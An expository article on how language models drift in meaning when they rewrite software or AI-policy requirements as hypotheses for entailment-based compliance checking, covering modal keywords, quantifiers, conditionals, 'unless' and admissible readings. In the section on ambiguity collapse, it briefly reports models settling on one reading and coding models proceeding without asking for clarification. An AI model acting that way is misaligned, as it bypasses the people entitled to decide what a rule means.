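# Modal and scope drift when language models rewrite requirements as hypotheses

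## Requirements, hypotheses and what a faithful rewrite preserves

A requirement is a sentence stating what a system, an agent or a text must, should, may or must not do. Software engineers, auditors and the people who oversee AI models often have to decide whether a text meets a requirement. For example, they may need to decide whether a chatbot's answer contains a warning required by its operator's policy, or whether a design document provides for the consent required by a data protection law. Textual entailment is one way to automate that decision. A program receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise is the text under examination, and the hypothesis is a declarative sentence that should be true when the text meets the requirement. The program checks whether the truth of the premise guarantees the truth of the hypothesis, or at least supports it on an ordinary reading.

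Few requirements are written in a form that can serve as a hypothesis, so somebody has to rewrite them, and a language model can do this quickly for hundreds of requirements. Drift is an unintended change of meaning during the rewrite, such as "every" becoming "some" or an exception being dropped. Its effect is easy to overlook, because even a flawless entailment checker evaluates only the hypothesis it is given, which no longer matches the requirement.

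### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

The general task is called natural language inference (NLI), or "recognizing textual entailment" in older work. Its three labels are entailment, when the hypothesis follows from the premise; contradiction, when the premise rules it out; and neutral, when the premise leaves it open. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (Santos, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with a one-line description of a soccer game in which several males are playing. The description entails that some men are playing a sport and is labeled as contradicting "the woman kicked the ball". It doesn't strictly rule out a woman joining the game, so the second label depends on how people ordinarily read a description of a scene. The two best-known collections of NLI examples, SNLI with 570,000 sentence pairs and MultiNLI with 430,000, use the same three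 labels, and a model trained on them learns to make everyday judgments of this kind rather than to construct proofs.

### Why a "shall" sentence becomes a statement

Under the accepted definition of inference, only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions. A command such as "Include a safety warning" is neither true nor false, yet people evidently do draw conclusions from commands. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* reproduces this puzzle, which the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen posed. A common response replaces truth with satisfaction. A person satisfies "Don't enter" by staying out and violates it by going in, and an ordinary statement can report whether the person stayed out.

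A sentence with "shall" or "must", such as "The assistant shall include a warning", has the grammar of a statement and can be read as a true report that such a rule exists, but it doesn't imply that the assistant includes a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that "it is obligatory that p" does not imply p, because people can violate obligations. The rule and the behaviour also need different evidence. A transcript of the assistant's answers can't confirm that the rule exists, because it doesn't record which rules exist. A policy document can, but it doesn't show what the assistant did.

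Santos and colleagues therefore rewrote their requirements before checking them. Requirements are normally in the optative mood, which describes what someone wishes to be true; they put theirs in the indicative, which describes what is true of the specification as it stands. (Whether a "must" may nevertheless stay in the hypothesis is a separate question of form.)

Writers of technical standards sometimes also phrase requirements as plain statements. Durusau and Knight (2021), in *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards*, the drafting guide of a standards consortium, recommend writing that an attribute "specifies a node type" rather than that it "MUST specify" one. A conformance clause elsewhere in the standard records the obligation, which a reader could not recover from the statement alone. Habib, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues (2026), in *ReqSeek*, a study of how to pick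 requirements out of long documents, give "The backend uses PostgreSQL" as an example of a sentence that is not a requirement. A hypothesis rewritten from a valid database requirement could have the same wording.

### The words for strength

Modal strength is the level of demand a requirement makes: mandatory, recommended, permitted or forbidden. The most widely cited definitions come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY marks an item as truly optional, but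 an implementation that leaves it out must still be prepared to work with one that includes it.

RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), clarifies that the key words have their special meanings only in capitals, so a lower-case "must" has its normal English sense. A rewriter therefore cannot treat capitalisation as cosmetic. Durusau and Knight warn that changing "must" to "MUST" changes what a specification requires of those who conform to it, and may oblige the editors to hold a public review. Leiba also notes that a lot of normative text uses none of the key words.

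Systems engineering has its own convention, set out in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The current edition is ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), and a third is at the committee-draft stage. In Habib and colleagues' summary, "shall" denotes a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation or preferred provision, "may" a permission or optional action, and "will" a fact, a future event or an intention. They also caution that a sentence containing a modal verb is a requirement only if it states an obligation or provision of the system that someone could verify.

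| Strength | IETF keyword | ISO keyword | If the system does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | MUST, SHALL, REQUIRED | shall | Violation |
| Recommended | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | should | Acceptable, given a good and considered reason |
| Permitted | MAY, OPTIONAL | may | No violation |
| Forbidden | MUST NOT, SHALL NOT | shall not | No violation; doing the forbidden thing is the violation |

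The ISO and IETF vocabularies differ in places. The ISO/IEC Directives, ISO's drafting rules for its standards, prohibit using "must" in place of "shall". As Durusau and Knight note, "may not" in these rules means that an action is not required. Most English speakers, however, would read "the assistant may not give a dose" as a ban. The IETF vocabulary has no MAY NOT.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

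A little notation makes the "may not" problem exact. Let O p stand for "it is obligatory that p", P p for "it is permitted that p" and F p for "it is forbidden that p", with ¬ for "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which writes these operators as OB, PE and IM, starts from obligation and defines the other two:

- P p = ¬O¬p: something is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it.
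- F p = O¬p: something is forbidden when there is an obligation to refrain from it.

It follows that F p is equivalent to ¬P p. We can also define obligation from permission. Substituting ¬p for p in the first definition gives P¬p = ¬O¬¬p, which simplifies to ¬O p, so O p is equivalent to ¬P¬p. In words, a thing is obligatory when leaving it out is not permitted.

The position of "not" matters most for rewriting. O¬p is a duty to refrain from p, while ¬O p is the absence of a duty to do p. On the everyday reading, "may not" means ¬P p, which is equivalent to O¬p, but on the ISO reading it means ¬O p. A model therefore turns a permission into a prohibition when it rewrites an ISO permission to omit something as a statement that the system never does it.

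The scheme assumes that obligations never conflict. O p guarantees P p only under that assumption, which real sets of requirements can violate. The scheme also has no natural place for SHOULD. Bradner allows departures from a SHOULD, so O p is too strong, but he allows them only for considered reasons, so P p is too weak. Any record of what a requirement demands therefore needs a separate mark for recommendations.

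### Two running examples

Two invented requirements for an AI assistant serve as examples throughout. Both use lower-case modals, but "must" and "should" here have the meanings Bradner gives the capitalised words. In an IETF document, the lower-case forms would have only their everyday sense.

R1: "The assistant must include a safety warning in every answer that gives a medication dose, unless the user has opted out."

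R2: "The assistant should cite a source for each statistic."

R1 imposes O w on each answer that gives a dose to a user who has not opted out, where w stands for "the answer includes a safety warning". The duty lapses for users who have opted out, which gives ¬O w but not F w. An assistant that warns these users anyway may be irritating, but it still complies with R1.

Let the premise be the transcript of a conversation together with the user's opt-out setting. A faithful hypothesis for R1 is then:

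"Every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose to a user who has not opted out includes a safety warning."

If the setting shows no opt-out and every answer that gives a dose includes its warning, the label is entailment. If the setting shows no opt-out but even one answer gives a dose without a warning, the label is contradiction. If an answer gives a dose without a warning and the record of the setting is missing, the premise doesn't settle the matter, so the right label is neutral and the practitioner needs to find out what the setting was.

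This hypothesis keeps R1's actor, the word "every", the trigger (giving a dose) and the exception. It leaves out the obligation, which must be recorded alongside it so that a contradiction counts as a violation. R1 itself is ambiguous about what qualifies as a "safety warning", and rewriting cannot resolve that.

The first hypothesis that has drifted is a loose description: "The assistant gives safety warnings with medication doses to users who have not opted out." It sounds like R1, but English speakers use such sentences to describe habits, which can have exceptions. If nine out of ten answers had the warning, many readers would call the sentence true, even though the tenth answer broke R1.

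The typical mistake with R2 is the opposite one. R2 is a recommendation, but when it is rewritten as "The assistant always cites a source for each statistic," any departure from it counts as a violation. Suppose a user pastes in a sales table and asks for the March figure, and the assistant gives the number without a citation. The fact that the user supplied the table may well be a valid reason for leaving the source out, in which case the answer complies with R2 but fails the hypothesis. Deleting "always" would not help much, because "each statistic" still allows no exceptions.

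A rewrite can also narrow the quantifier's scope, as in "Every answer in the transcript that gives a dose of a prescription medicine to a user who has not opted out includes a safety warning." This still begins with "every", but it covers fewer answers, and doses of over-the-counter painkillers go unchecked. Or it can drop a condition, as in "Every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose includes a safety warning." This is stricter than the faithful version because it also requires warnings for users who opted out.

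### Weakened, strengthened and incomparable hypotheses

We can distinguish these cases by comparing two sets of outputs. Let C be the set of outputs that comply with the requirement, and T the set of outputs that make the hypothesis true. For a faithful hypothesis, T equals C. A hypothesis is weakened if some output makes it true but violates the requirement, and strengthened if some output complies with the requirement but makes the hypothesis false. If both happen, the hypothesis and the requirement are incomparable, meaning that neither is stricter than the other.

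A checker that applies the hypothesis without error passes exactly the outputs in T. Its false passes are the outputs in T but not in C, and its false failures are those in C but not in T. Weakening the requirement therefore produces false passes, and strengthening it produces false failures. A real checker may add errors of its own.

The table applies this to four transcripts and three altered versions of the faithful hypothesis for R1. The last version replaces "every answer" with "at least one answer".

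| Transcript | R1 | Prescription medicines only | Exception dropped | "At least one answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription dose with a warning; no opt-out | Complies | True | True | True |
| Prescription dose with a warning, then a painkiller dose without one; no opt-out | Violates | True: false pass | False | True: false pass |
| Prescription dose without a warning; user has opted out | Complies | True | False: false failure | False: false failure |
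| No dose in any answer | Complies | True | True | False: false failure |

Changing "every" to "at least one" can make a test stricter, as the last column shows, although it weakens the test in the second transcript. If no answer in a transcript gives a dose, a requirement on "every answer that gives a dose" is met automatically, but a requirement on "at least one" such answer is not. The change therefore makes the test easier for assistants that readily give doses and harder for those that tend not to.

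A drifted hypothesis causes more wrong verdicts when more outputs fall in the gap between T and C. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with a dose, 100 of them go to users who have opted out of the warning, and 80 of those 100 omit it. Dropping the exception then creates 80 false failures. If few users opt out, the same mistake could go unnoticed for months. False passes are probably harder to catch, since people tend to investigate failures more than passes.

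### How NLI came to requirements

Requirements engineers thought in terms of entailment well before language models. In the 1990s Zave and Jackson proposed the satisfaction argument, S, K ⊢ R, in which the specification S and domain knowledge K together suffice to establish the requirement R. Around 2024, researchers began to make such judgments about ordinary prose.

Fazelnia, Koscinski and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Use of Natural Language Inference (NLI) in Requirements Engineering*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on three tasks. Two of these were sorting requirements by type and spotting badly written ones. In both, the requirement was the premise, the reverse of its role in compliance checking, and the hypothesis described a category, such as "this requirement is about keeping user sensitive information private". They also used only two labels, with no neutral label.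 F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 83% for the first task and above 80% for the second.

On the third task, finding conflicts between requirements, F1 ranged from 22% to 55% across seven projects, which still beat the ChatGPT of the time. Both premise and hypothesis were requirements that kept their "shall", and requirements can conflict without contradicting each other as statements. In one pair from the data, the first requirement forbids a class of telephone accounts to have virtual circuits, and the second has the system deactivate those accounts' circuits for non-payment. The pair is labelled a contradiction, and an engineer would surely want to hear about it, yet a system in which no such account ever has a circuit satisfies both requirements. The difficulty of the examples may explain the low scores as much as this mismatch does.

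The study by Santos and colleagues is closer to compliance checking. They took eight requirements for valid consent from official guidance on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, rewrote them as statements, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether descriptions of mobile apps satisfied them. On 300 test descriptions, each put to the model ten times, GPT-4 was right 96.7% of the time when the description satisfied the statement and 93.2% when it did not. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 was right 88.9% and 48.6% of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy on descriptions that did not satisfy the statement rose to 71.6% when the prompt called the sentence a "statement" to judge true or false instead of a "requirement" to satisfy, but GPT-4 did slightly worse with that wording. Both models are long out of date, and the study did not test the requirements in their original grammatical mood, so we can't tell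 from it how much the rewriting helped.

It also did not test whether the rewrites were faithful, and some were not entirely faithful. According to the summary of the guidance, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and people must be able to do so "at any given time". The statement for the models omits the quoted phrase. Another requirement lists six things that the data subject must learn, including the controller's identity and the right to withdraw, but the statement reads "The data subject is properly informed."

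The overall formula for freely given consent also has a polarity problem. It contains "not D", with D for detriment, but the statement labelled D already describes the absence of detriment: "The data subject can refuse or withdraw consent and incur no detriment." With that statement substituted for D, the formula requires that users suffer some detriment for refusing. Presumably D in the formula stood for the detriment itself.

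These slips probably did little harm in the experiment, because every prompt also contained the full definition of the requirement and the model could fill in what the statement left out. An NLI model that receives only a premise and a hypothesis can't do this. If an app lets users withdraw consent with a single tap, but only during their first month, the model could correctly find that withdrawing is as easy as consenting was and pass the app, even though it breaks the rule.

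## Recording what the original requirement demands

A requirement record lists what a requirement contains under eight fields: actor, action, modal strength, polarity, quantifier, condition, exception and threshold. Someone should fill it in before a model rewrites the requirement, because it makes omissions much easier to notice in a sentence that reads well. When Santos and colleagues rewrote the rule on withdrawing consent, for example, their version left out the phrase "and at any given time".

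The order matters because people tend to settle on a meaning without noticing. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity, call it "unrecognized disambiguation" when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one. Their example is a rule that a water tank's pumps must stop once the level has been "above 100 meters" for more than four seconds. The level could mean the mean over those seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers on the project assumed the minimum. In a tank with large, fast waves, the level keeps dipping below 100 meters, so the water could get dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Berry and colleagues admit that they saw no ambiguity either, because they didn't know about the waves. Someone who starts from a model's rewrite is probably even worse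 off, since the rewrite supplies the first meaning that comes to mind.

### Filling in the fields

A first record for R1, the rule on safety warnings, and R2, the rule on citing sources, looks like this:

| Field | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The assistant | The assistant |
| Action | Include a safety warning in the answer | Cite a source |
| Modal strength | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Polarity | Positive (do it) | Positive (do it) |
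| Quantifier | Every answer | Each statistic |
| Condition | The answer gives a medication dose | None stated |
| Exception | The user has opted out | None stated |
| Threshold | None stated | None stated |

The entries should keep the requirement's wording where possible. If "safety warning" is recorded as "disclaimer", the drift has already happened, and later comparisons with the record won't reveal it.

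The actor is obvious here, but many requirements are in the passive. "A safety warning must be included" leaves open whether the assistant has to write the warning or whether a fixed banner in the app would be enough.

Modal strength depends on the convention of the source document, as the two meanings of "may not" showed. Polarity records whether the requirement is to do the action or to avoid it. Recording a prohibition as "forbidden" and also wording the action negatively reverses the rule, because forbidding the assistant from not naming a drug requires it to name one.

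"None stated" is better than a blank, which could mean that nobody looked. It also makes additions visible. If a model's rewrite of R2 exempts statistics that the user supplied, the exception may be sensible, but it isn't in R2, which leaves room for such cases only through the word "should". With both the requirement and the rewrite recorded in this form, a program can compare them field by field.

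### Quantifiers and thresholds

"All" seems precise, but with a plural noun it can be unclear whether a statement applies to each member of a group or to the group as a whole. Berry and colleagues give the example "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch", which could describe one switch for the whole room or one for each light. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", the two readings differ in the order of the quantifiers:

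- ∃s ∀l (l is connected to s): some switch s controls every light l.
- ∀l ∃s (l is connected to s): every light l has a switch s, possibly its own.

Often readers can tell only from background knowledge whether a plural refers to each member or to the whole group. "Students enroll in six courses per term" is about each student, while "Students enroll in hundreds of courses per term" is about the student body. Berry and colleagues advise writers to use "each" for the members and to keep "all" for the group.

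R2 follows this advice, and "each statistic" clearly includes every statistic. It is unclear whether five figures from the same report need five citations or just one link at the end, so the record needs a note on that. If R2 had been worded as "a source for all statistics", some readers might also have looked for a single source that covers everything.

*How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang, 2020) measured how often people misread quantifiers. The 51 participants, most with a background in computer science and only 6% native English speakers, read 18 short sentences about a machine maintenance system and chose which of three pictures matched each one. About 10% made a mistake with "All registered machines must be provided in the database", which was not unusual for the quantifiers tested. The researchers had fixed the correct answers in advance,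 so these are comprehension errors, and the figure doesn't measure how many readers would defend a different reading of "all".

Participants did far worse on the sentence with "more than 5". Almost 60% got it wrong, and many of them included exactly five. Winter and colleagues recommend phrases that include their end point, such as "at least" and "at most", over "more than" and "less than". A rewriter can't simply swap the words, though, because "more than 5 defects" means "at least 6 defects", not "at least 5". For a continuous quantity, such as temperature, "more than" has no exact equivalent with "at least".

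Other phrasings also leave end points unclear. Berry and colleagues discuss a rule about a display format "for up to 12 aircraft", which may or may not cover exactly 12. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) mentions a hemodialysis specification with one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so both apply to a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The threshold field should therefore hold the number, the unit and a sign such as ≥ or >.

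### What a condition says about the opposite case

The requirement "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" is ambiguous about what should happen when there is no error. It may leave that case open, so that the error is only a sufficient condition for the message. Or it may forbid the message in that case, which makes the error a necessary condition too, and "if" then means "if and only if".

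Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed 104 people who write, check, maintain or implement requirements in industry. Each participant read twelve conditionals: four from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, four from NASA and ESA documents about aerospace systems, and four that repeated the car-door sentences with abstract events ("event A") in place of the real ones. Each set of four used "if", "when", "while" and "after" in one sentence each. Participants said what happens if the condition does not occur, and when the result should occur relative to the condition.

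Respondents read the condition as only sufficient in 51% of the 1,248 answers about the opposite case, and as also necessary in 46.9%. In the other 2.1%, they said the result occurs "nevertheless", an option the researchers had added to catch careless reading.

Domain knowledge shifted the answers slightly but did not produce agreement. For the car door, which the researchers assumed everyone understood, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as also necessary and 45% as only sufficient. "Only sufficient" was ahead for the aerospace sentences (53.1%) and the abstract ones (55%). This difference was statistically significant but weak. Perhaps people who know how a car door ought to behave use that knowledge to infer what should happen when the condition is false. If so, domain experts are good judges of what the author wanted but may not notice that the text doesn't say it. Years of experience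 with requirements had no detectable effect on these answers.

The choice of word affected how participants interpreted timing more than how they interpreted necessity. They largely agreed that "while" means the result happens at the same time as the condition. They were divided over whether "after" means immediately afterwards or at some indefinite later point, and they disagreed most about the timing of "if" and "when". None of the four words settled whether the condition was necessary. One sentence with "if" reached 80% agreement on "only sufficient", but the other two with "if" did not. More than half of the participants gave the same pair of answers to the two questions for only two of the twelve sentences. About 94% of participants worked in Germany and about 94% were not native English speakers, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

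A formula in the record can still misstate the requirement. Fischbach and colleagues express the "also necessary" reading as □(¬F ⇒ ¬◇G), where F is the condition, G the result, □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some later time". Read strictly, this means that if there is no error at nine o'clock, no error message may ever appear after nine, even if an error occurs at ten. Participants surely meant only that no message should appear without an error to cause it. A formula should therefore come with a plain sentence and an example that people can check.

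### What "unless" leaves open in R1

None of the twelve conditionals contained "unless", but the exception in R1 raises a similar question. Once a user has opted out, does R1 forbid the warning or merely stop requiring it? Consider an answer that gives a dose, and let w stand for "the answer includes a safety warning" and n for "the user has not opted out". With O for obligation, the two readings are:

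- Exempting: n → O w. The assistant must warn users who have not opted out, and R1 demands nothing for the rest.
- Suppressing: O(w ↔ n). The assistant must warn users who have not opted out and must not warn those who have.

The faithful hypothesis used for R1 so far assumes the exempting reading, which R1's grammar supports. Even if "unless" means "if and only if not", it applies to the duty, giving O w ↔ n. After an opt-out, this yields ¬O w, which removes the duty to warn but does not ban warning. R1 bans warning after an opt-out only if the "only if" belongs inside the obligation. Still, a product manager who wrote R1 after complaints about repetitive warnings could well have meant the ban.

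Von Fintel's *Exceptive Conditionals* (1991) analyses "unless" as subtracting exceptions from a generalisation, much as "but" does in "every student but John". As Nadathur and Lassiter interpret this account in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" is true only if no blue marble has a dot. They tested this with 155 people who judged descriptions of displays of 20 red and blue marbles. When every red marble had a dot and no blue one did, 97.9% accepted the sentence. When some blue marbles also had dots, between 41% and 66% accepted it, compared with 2.4% for plainly false sentences. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that listeners infer that the generalisation does not hold for the exceptions, and that speakers can cancel this inference. For example, a speaker can say "The answer is no unless you ask" and add that it may still be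 no if you do.

But when all the blue marbles had dots too, only 14.7% accepted the sentence. An assistant that warns everybody, including users who have opted out, complies with R1 on the exempting reading. If people treat answers as they treated marbles, though, most would reject "Every answer that gives a dose includes a warning unless the user has opted out" as a description of its behavior. If the hypothesis keeps "unless", an assistant that has broken no rule may therefore be marked as failing.

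### Admissible readings and ambiguity collapse

An admissible reading of a requirement is one that its authors or competent readers accept. Both readings of "unless" belong in the record for R1 until someone with the authority to choose between them does so. It helps to attach a test case that satisfies one reading and violates the other, such as a user who has opted out, asks for a dose and still gets a warning.

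*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Safety warning" is mostly vague, since "Ask your pharmacist if unsure" may or may not be one. Listing possible readings of the term won't help much, but a few examples of what does and doesn't count will.

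One way to find a requirement's possible readings is to give it to ten people and see whether they interpret it in the same way, a test that Berry and colleagues attribute to the software engineer Alan Davis. They add that an eleventh person might still find another meaning. A method that takes less effort is to have a language model translate the requirement several times and compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* describes doing this for 64 hemodialysis requirements, translating each into logical formulas five times and using a program to test whether the formulas are equivalent. This flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and none after an automatic clarification of the wording. The model had become consistent, but it could be consistently wrong about what the requirements' authors wanted. Repeated sampling also can't reveal a reading that the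 model never produces.

When a model rewrites an ambiguous requirement only once, its output doesn't show that other interpretations were possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model returns one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law had prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that. People and courts also choose interpretations, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models do so at a much larger scale, that users often treat the output as final, and that there is usually no way to appeal. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which coding models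 proceeded without asking for clarification in over 63% of ambiguous cases. Today's models may ask more often, but a prompt that demands one hypothesis per requirement gives them no opportunity to ask.

One objection is that a check needs a definite reading, because an entailment model returns one label for each hypothesis and has no label for "it depends what you mean". Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to select an interpretation to be useful. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, go further and treat disagreement between interpreters as something to reduce. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in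 more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions on how to interpret the rule, such as to read it narrowly or according to its purpose.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats reasonable disagreement as noise. They argue that if five models agreed on what is good for humanity, the agreement would only hide a contested choice. This seems largely right for rules about humanity's benefit. But someone who checks R1 can meet both demands by fixing a reading and recording who chose it and which alternatives they rejected. Then an auditor who sees "passed" can find out which version of R1 the assistant passed.

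### Ask the author, keep every reading, or adopt a convention

Asking the person who wrote a requirement is the most direct way to settle what it means. Berry and colleagues suggest that comparing different people's interpretations of a document and stating an interpretation back to its author are perhaps the two most effective techniques for finding ambiguities. Both take time, and people who write specifications often move on to other projects.

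Narrow questions save some of that time. Fischbach and colleagues suggest showing practitioners the opposite case of a conditional and asking whether it also holds. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents a program that translates requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time. When a requirement is ambiguous, the program generates several candidate formulas, turns them back into plain language and asks the user only about the points where the formulas differ. The tool in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language* (2026) ties each question to one ambiguous term. We could ask R1's author a question that requires no knowledge of formal logic: "A user has opted out and the assistant warns them anyway. Has it broken the rule?"

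If nobody can answer, the practitioner can write one hypothesis per reading and run them all. Often the choice affects very few outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with a dose, only the 20 that warned a user who had opted out get different verdicts on the exempting and suppressing readings, which is few enough for a person to review. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar content moderation system, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy and any case with inconsistent verdicts goes back to the people who make the policy.

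The number of hypotheses can grow quickly, however, because k independent ambiguities with two readings each give 2^k combinations. Five ambiguities produce 32. The practitioner also has to decide what counts as a pass when an output passes on some readings and fails on others. Accepting a pass on any one reading is lenient towards the system under test, while requiring a pass on every reading may impose demands that the requirement's author never made.

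A house convention settles a recurring ambiguity once. An organisation might decide that "up to 12" includes 12, or that an exception lifts a duty and never creates a ban. Berry and colleagues give the example of a rule that "and" binds more tightly than "or", and point out that writers and readers must both know the rule. That dependence is a weakness when requirements come from outside or predate the convention. Fischbach and colleagues mention an existing proposal to read every conditional as "if and only if". Judging by their survey, this reading would contradict about half of practitioners' answers, and the opposite convention would contradict almost as many. Conventions may also work for some rules and not for others. He and colleagues found that only a few of their twelve interpretive instructions reduced disagreement about a rule on desiring only humanity's benefit.

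For a safety rule like R1, it is worth waiting for the author's answer, and running both hypotheses is a good stopgap. Conventions work well for end points and connectives because these recur in hundreds of requirements and are rarely worth a meeting.

### Choosing a reading or drifting from all of them

Recording the admissible readings lets us separate drift from a legitimate choice of reading. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the sets of outputs that comply with the requirement on each reading, and let T again be the set of outputs that make the hypothesis true. If T equals one of the C sets, the rewriter has chosen a reading; otherwise, the meaning has drifted. A hypothesis for R1 that counts any warning after an opt-out as a failure is a legitimate choice as long as the suppressing reading is on the list. One that asks for a warning in "at least one answer" is wrong on both readings. Once the requirement's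 author has picked a reading, the others come off the list, and a hypothesis that matches one of them has also drifted.

Copying the ambiguous words into the hypothesis leaves the entailment model to interpret them, and it may do so differently from one transcript to the next.

The rules that He and colleagues used include a rewrite that doesn't match any reading of the original. One of Anthropic's original rules asks for whichever of two responses "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". In the adapted version, the response "must support and encourage" these values. The original is a comparison, so a response can win without encouraging brotherhood at all. For example, a polite soup recipe would win against a rude one. Taken literally, the adapted rule would reject both recipes. Some of the disagreement between the five models may come from changes like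 this, since it's hard to say how a strict duty to encourage brotherhood applies to a recipe.

He and colleagues also had a model revise five disputed rules until interpreters agreed more. One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision said that it must not "promote or condone" it. (Their lists of rules give this order, but their discussion reverses it.) Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is an even split. The revision replaced a duty to speak against torture with a ban on endorsing it, so a response that never mentions torture would comply. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

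## Choosing the form of the hypothesis

A requirement record and a chosen reading determine what a hypothesis must express, but not what kind of sentence it should be. R1, the rule on safety warnings, could become a description of one answer, a description of the assistant's habits, a statement of its duties, or a verdict that an answer complies. Each form suits a different premise. If a hypothesis is paired with the wrong premise, it can get the same label for a good output and a bad one, however carefully it is worded.

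### Four forms of R1 and R2

| Form | R1 | R2 | Suitable premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-output description | "This answer includes a safety warning." | "This answer cites a source for each statistic." | One answer |
| Generic description | "The assistant includes safety warnings when it gives medication doses, unless the user has opted out." | "The assistant cites sources for statistics." | A product description or a tester's summary |
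| Normative statement | "The assistant is required to include a safety warning in every answer that gives a medication dose, unless the user has opted out." | "The assistant has a recommendation to cite a source for each statistic." | A policy, contract or set of instructions |
| Compliance statement | "This answer complies with R1." | "This answer complies with R2." | One answer, together with the text of the requirement |

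The single-output description is the easiest to judge, because the model only has to look for a warning in a short text. But it leaves out R1's obligation, quantifier, condition and exception, so the surrounding program has to supply them. The program should test the hypothesis on every answer that gives a dose to a user who has not opted out, and on no others. For example, an answer about train times has no warning, so the hypothesis is false for it, but the answer does not violate R1. A hypothesis about "every answer in the transcript" keeps the quantifier and the condition in the sentence, but the model has to find every dose in a long conversation.

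The generic description is too weak for R1, as the earlier example of a loose description showed. It doesn't fit R2 either, although both allow exceptions. R2 allows them only for a good reason, however common they are, while the generic allows any lapse that is rare enough. If an assistant carelessly omits one citation in fifty, the generic is still true, even though those omissions violate R2.

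The normative statement keeps the requirement's modal strength but doesn't describe what the assistant does, so a policy can entail the statement even if the assistant routinely ignores the policy.

The compliance statement doesn't rewrite the requirement, so its wording can't drift. It is also true for the answer about train times, as it should be. However, it doesn't show how the model interprets R1. The model has to work out what R1 requires each time it gives a verdict, and there is no written interpretation that someone could check to see whether it took the exception into account. An NLI model can't judge the statement unless it also receives the text of R1.

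### When "must" can go

For a single answer, dropping "must" is harmless if a separate tag records the modal strength. A contradiction then counts as a violation of R1 but only a departure from R2.

Dropping "must" from the hypothesis changes the verdict when the premise is a policy. Suppose three drafts of an operator's policy state that the assistant "must", "should" and "may" include a safety warning with every dose. None of them strictly entails "The assistant includes a safety warning with every dose", because assistants can break rules, disregard advice and leave permissions unused. A strict model would label all three drafts neutral. A lenient model that reads a policy as a description of what the assistant does could label all three entailment. Either way, the check doesn't distinguish a binding policy from an optional one. The normative hypothesis, "The assistant is required to include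 a safety warning with every dose", does distinguish them, because only the draft with "must" entails it.

Design documents need a hypothesis about what the design guarantees, such as "Under this design, every answer that gives a dose to a user who has not opted out includes a safety warning." This has no "must", but "every" makes it strict. A design in which the assistant "can display" a warning doesn't guarantee one, so the right label is neutral. If a rewriter shortens the hypothesis to "The design includes safety warnings", the design with the optional warning will probably pass.

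### Jørgensen's dilemma and conditions of satisfaction

Using descriptions to check requirements relies on one answer to Jørgensen's dilemma, the puzzle of how people can draw conclusions from commands when commands are neither true nor false. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* sets out a procedure that Walter Dubislav devised and Jørgensen endorsed. The procedure starts with a command, such as "Thou shalt not kill," and describes what would be true if everybody obeyed it, which is that no human being kills another. Cain and Abel are human beings, so Cain does not kill Abel. The last step turns this description back into a command, "Cain shall not kill Abel."

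A compliance check needs only the step from the command to the description. This step has broad support, even among philosophers who deny that reasoning with commands reduces to reasoning with descriptions. They accept what *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* calls Weinberger's Principle: each imperative has a corresponding descriptive sentence that is true if people satisfy the imperative and false if they violate it. The paper argues that there is no logic of imperatives, but it also points out that one can accept the principle without accepting Dubislav's way of deriving new commands. Checking an output against a requirement is therefore easier to defend than deriving one requirement from another.

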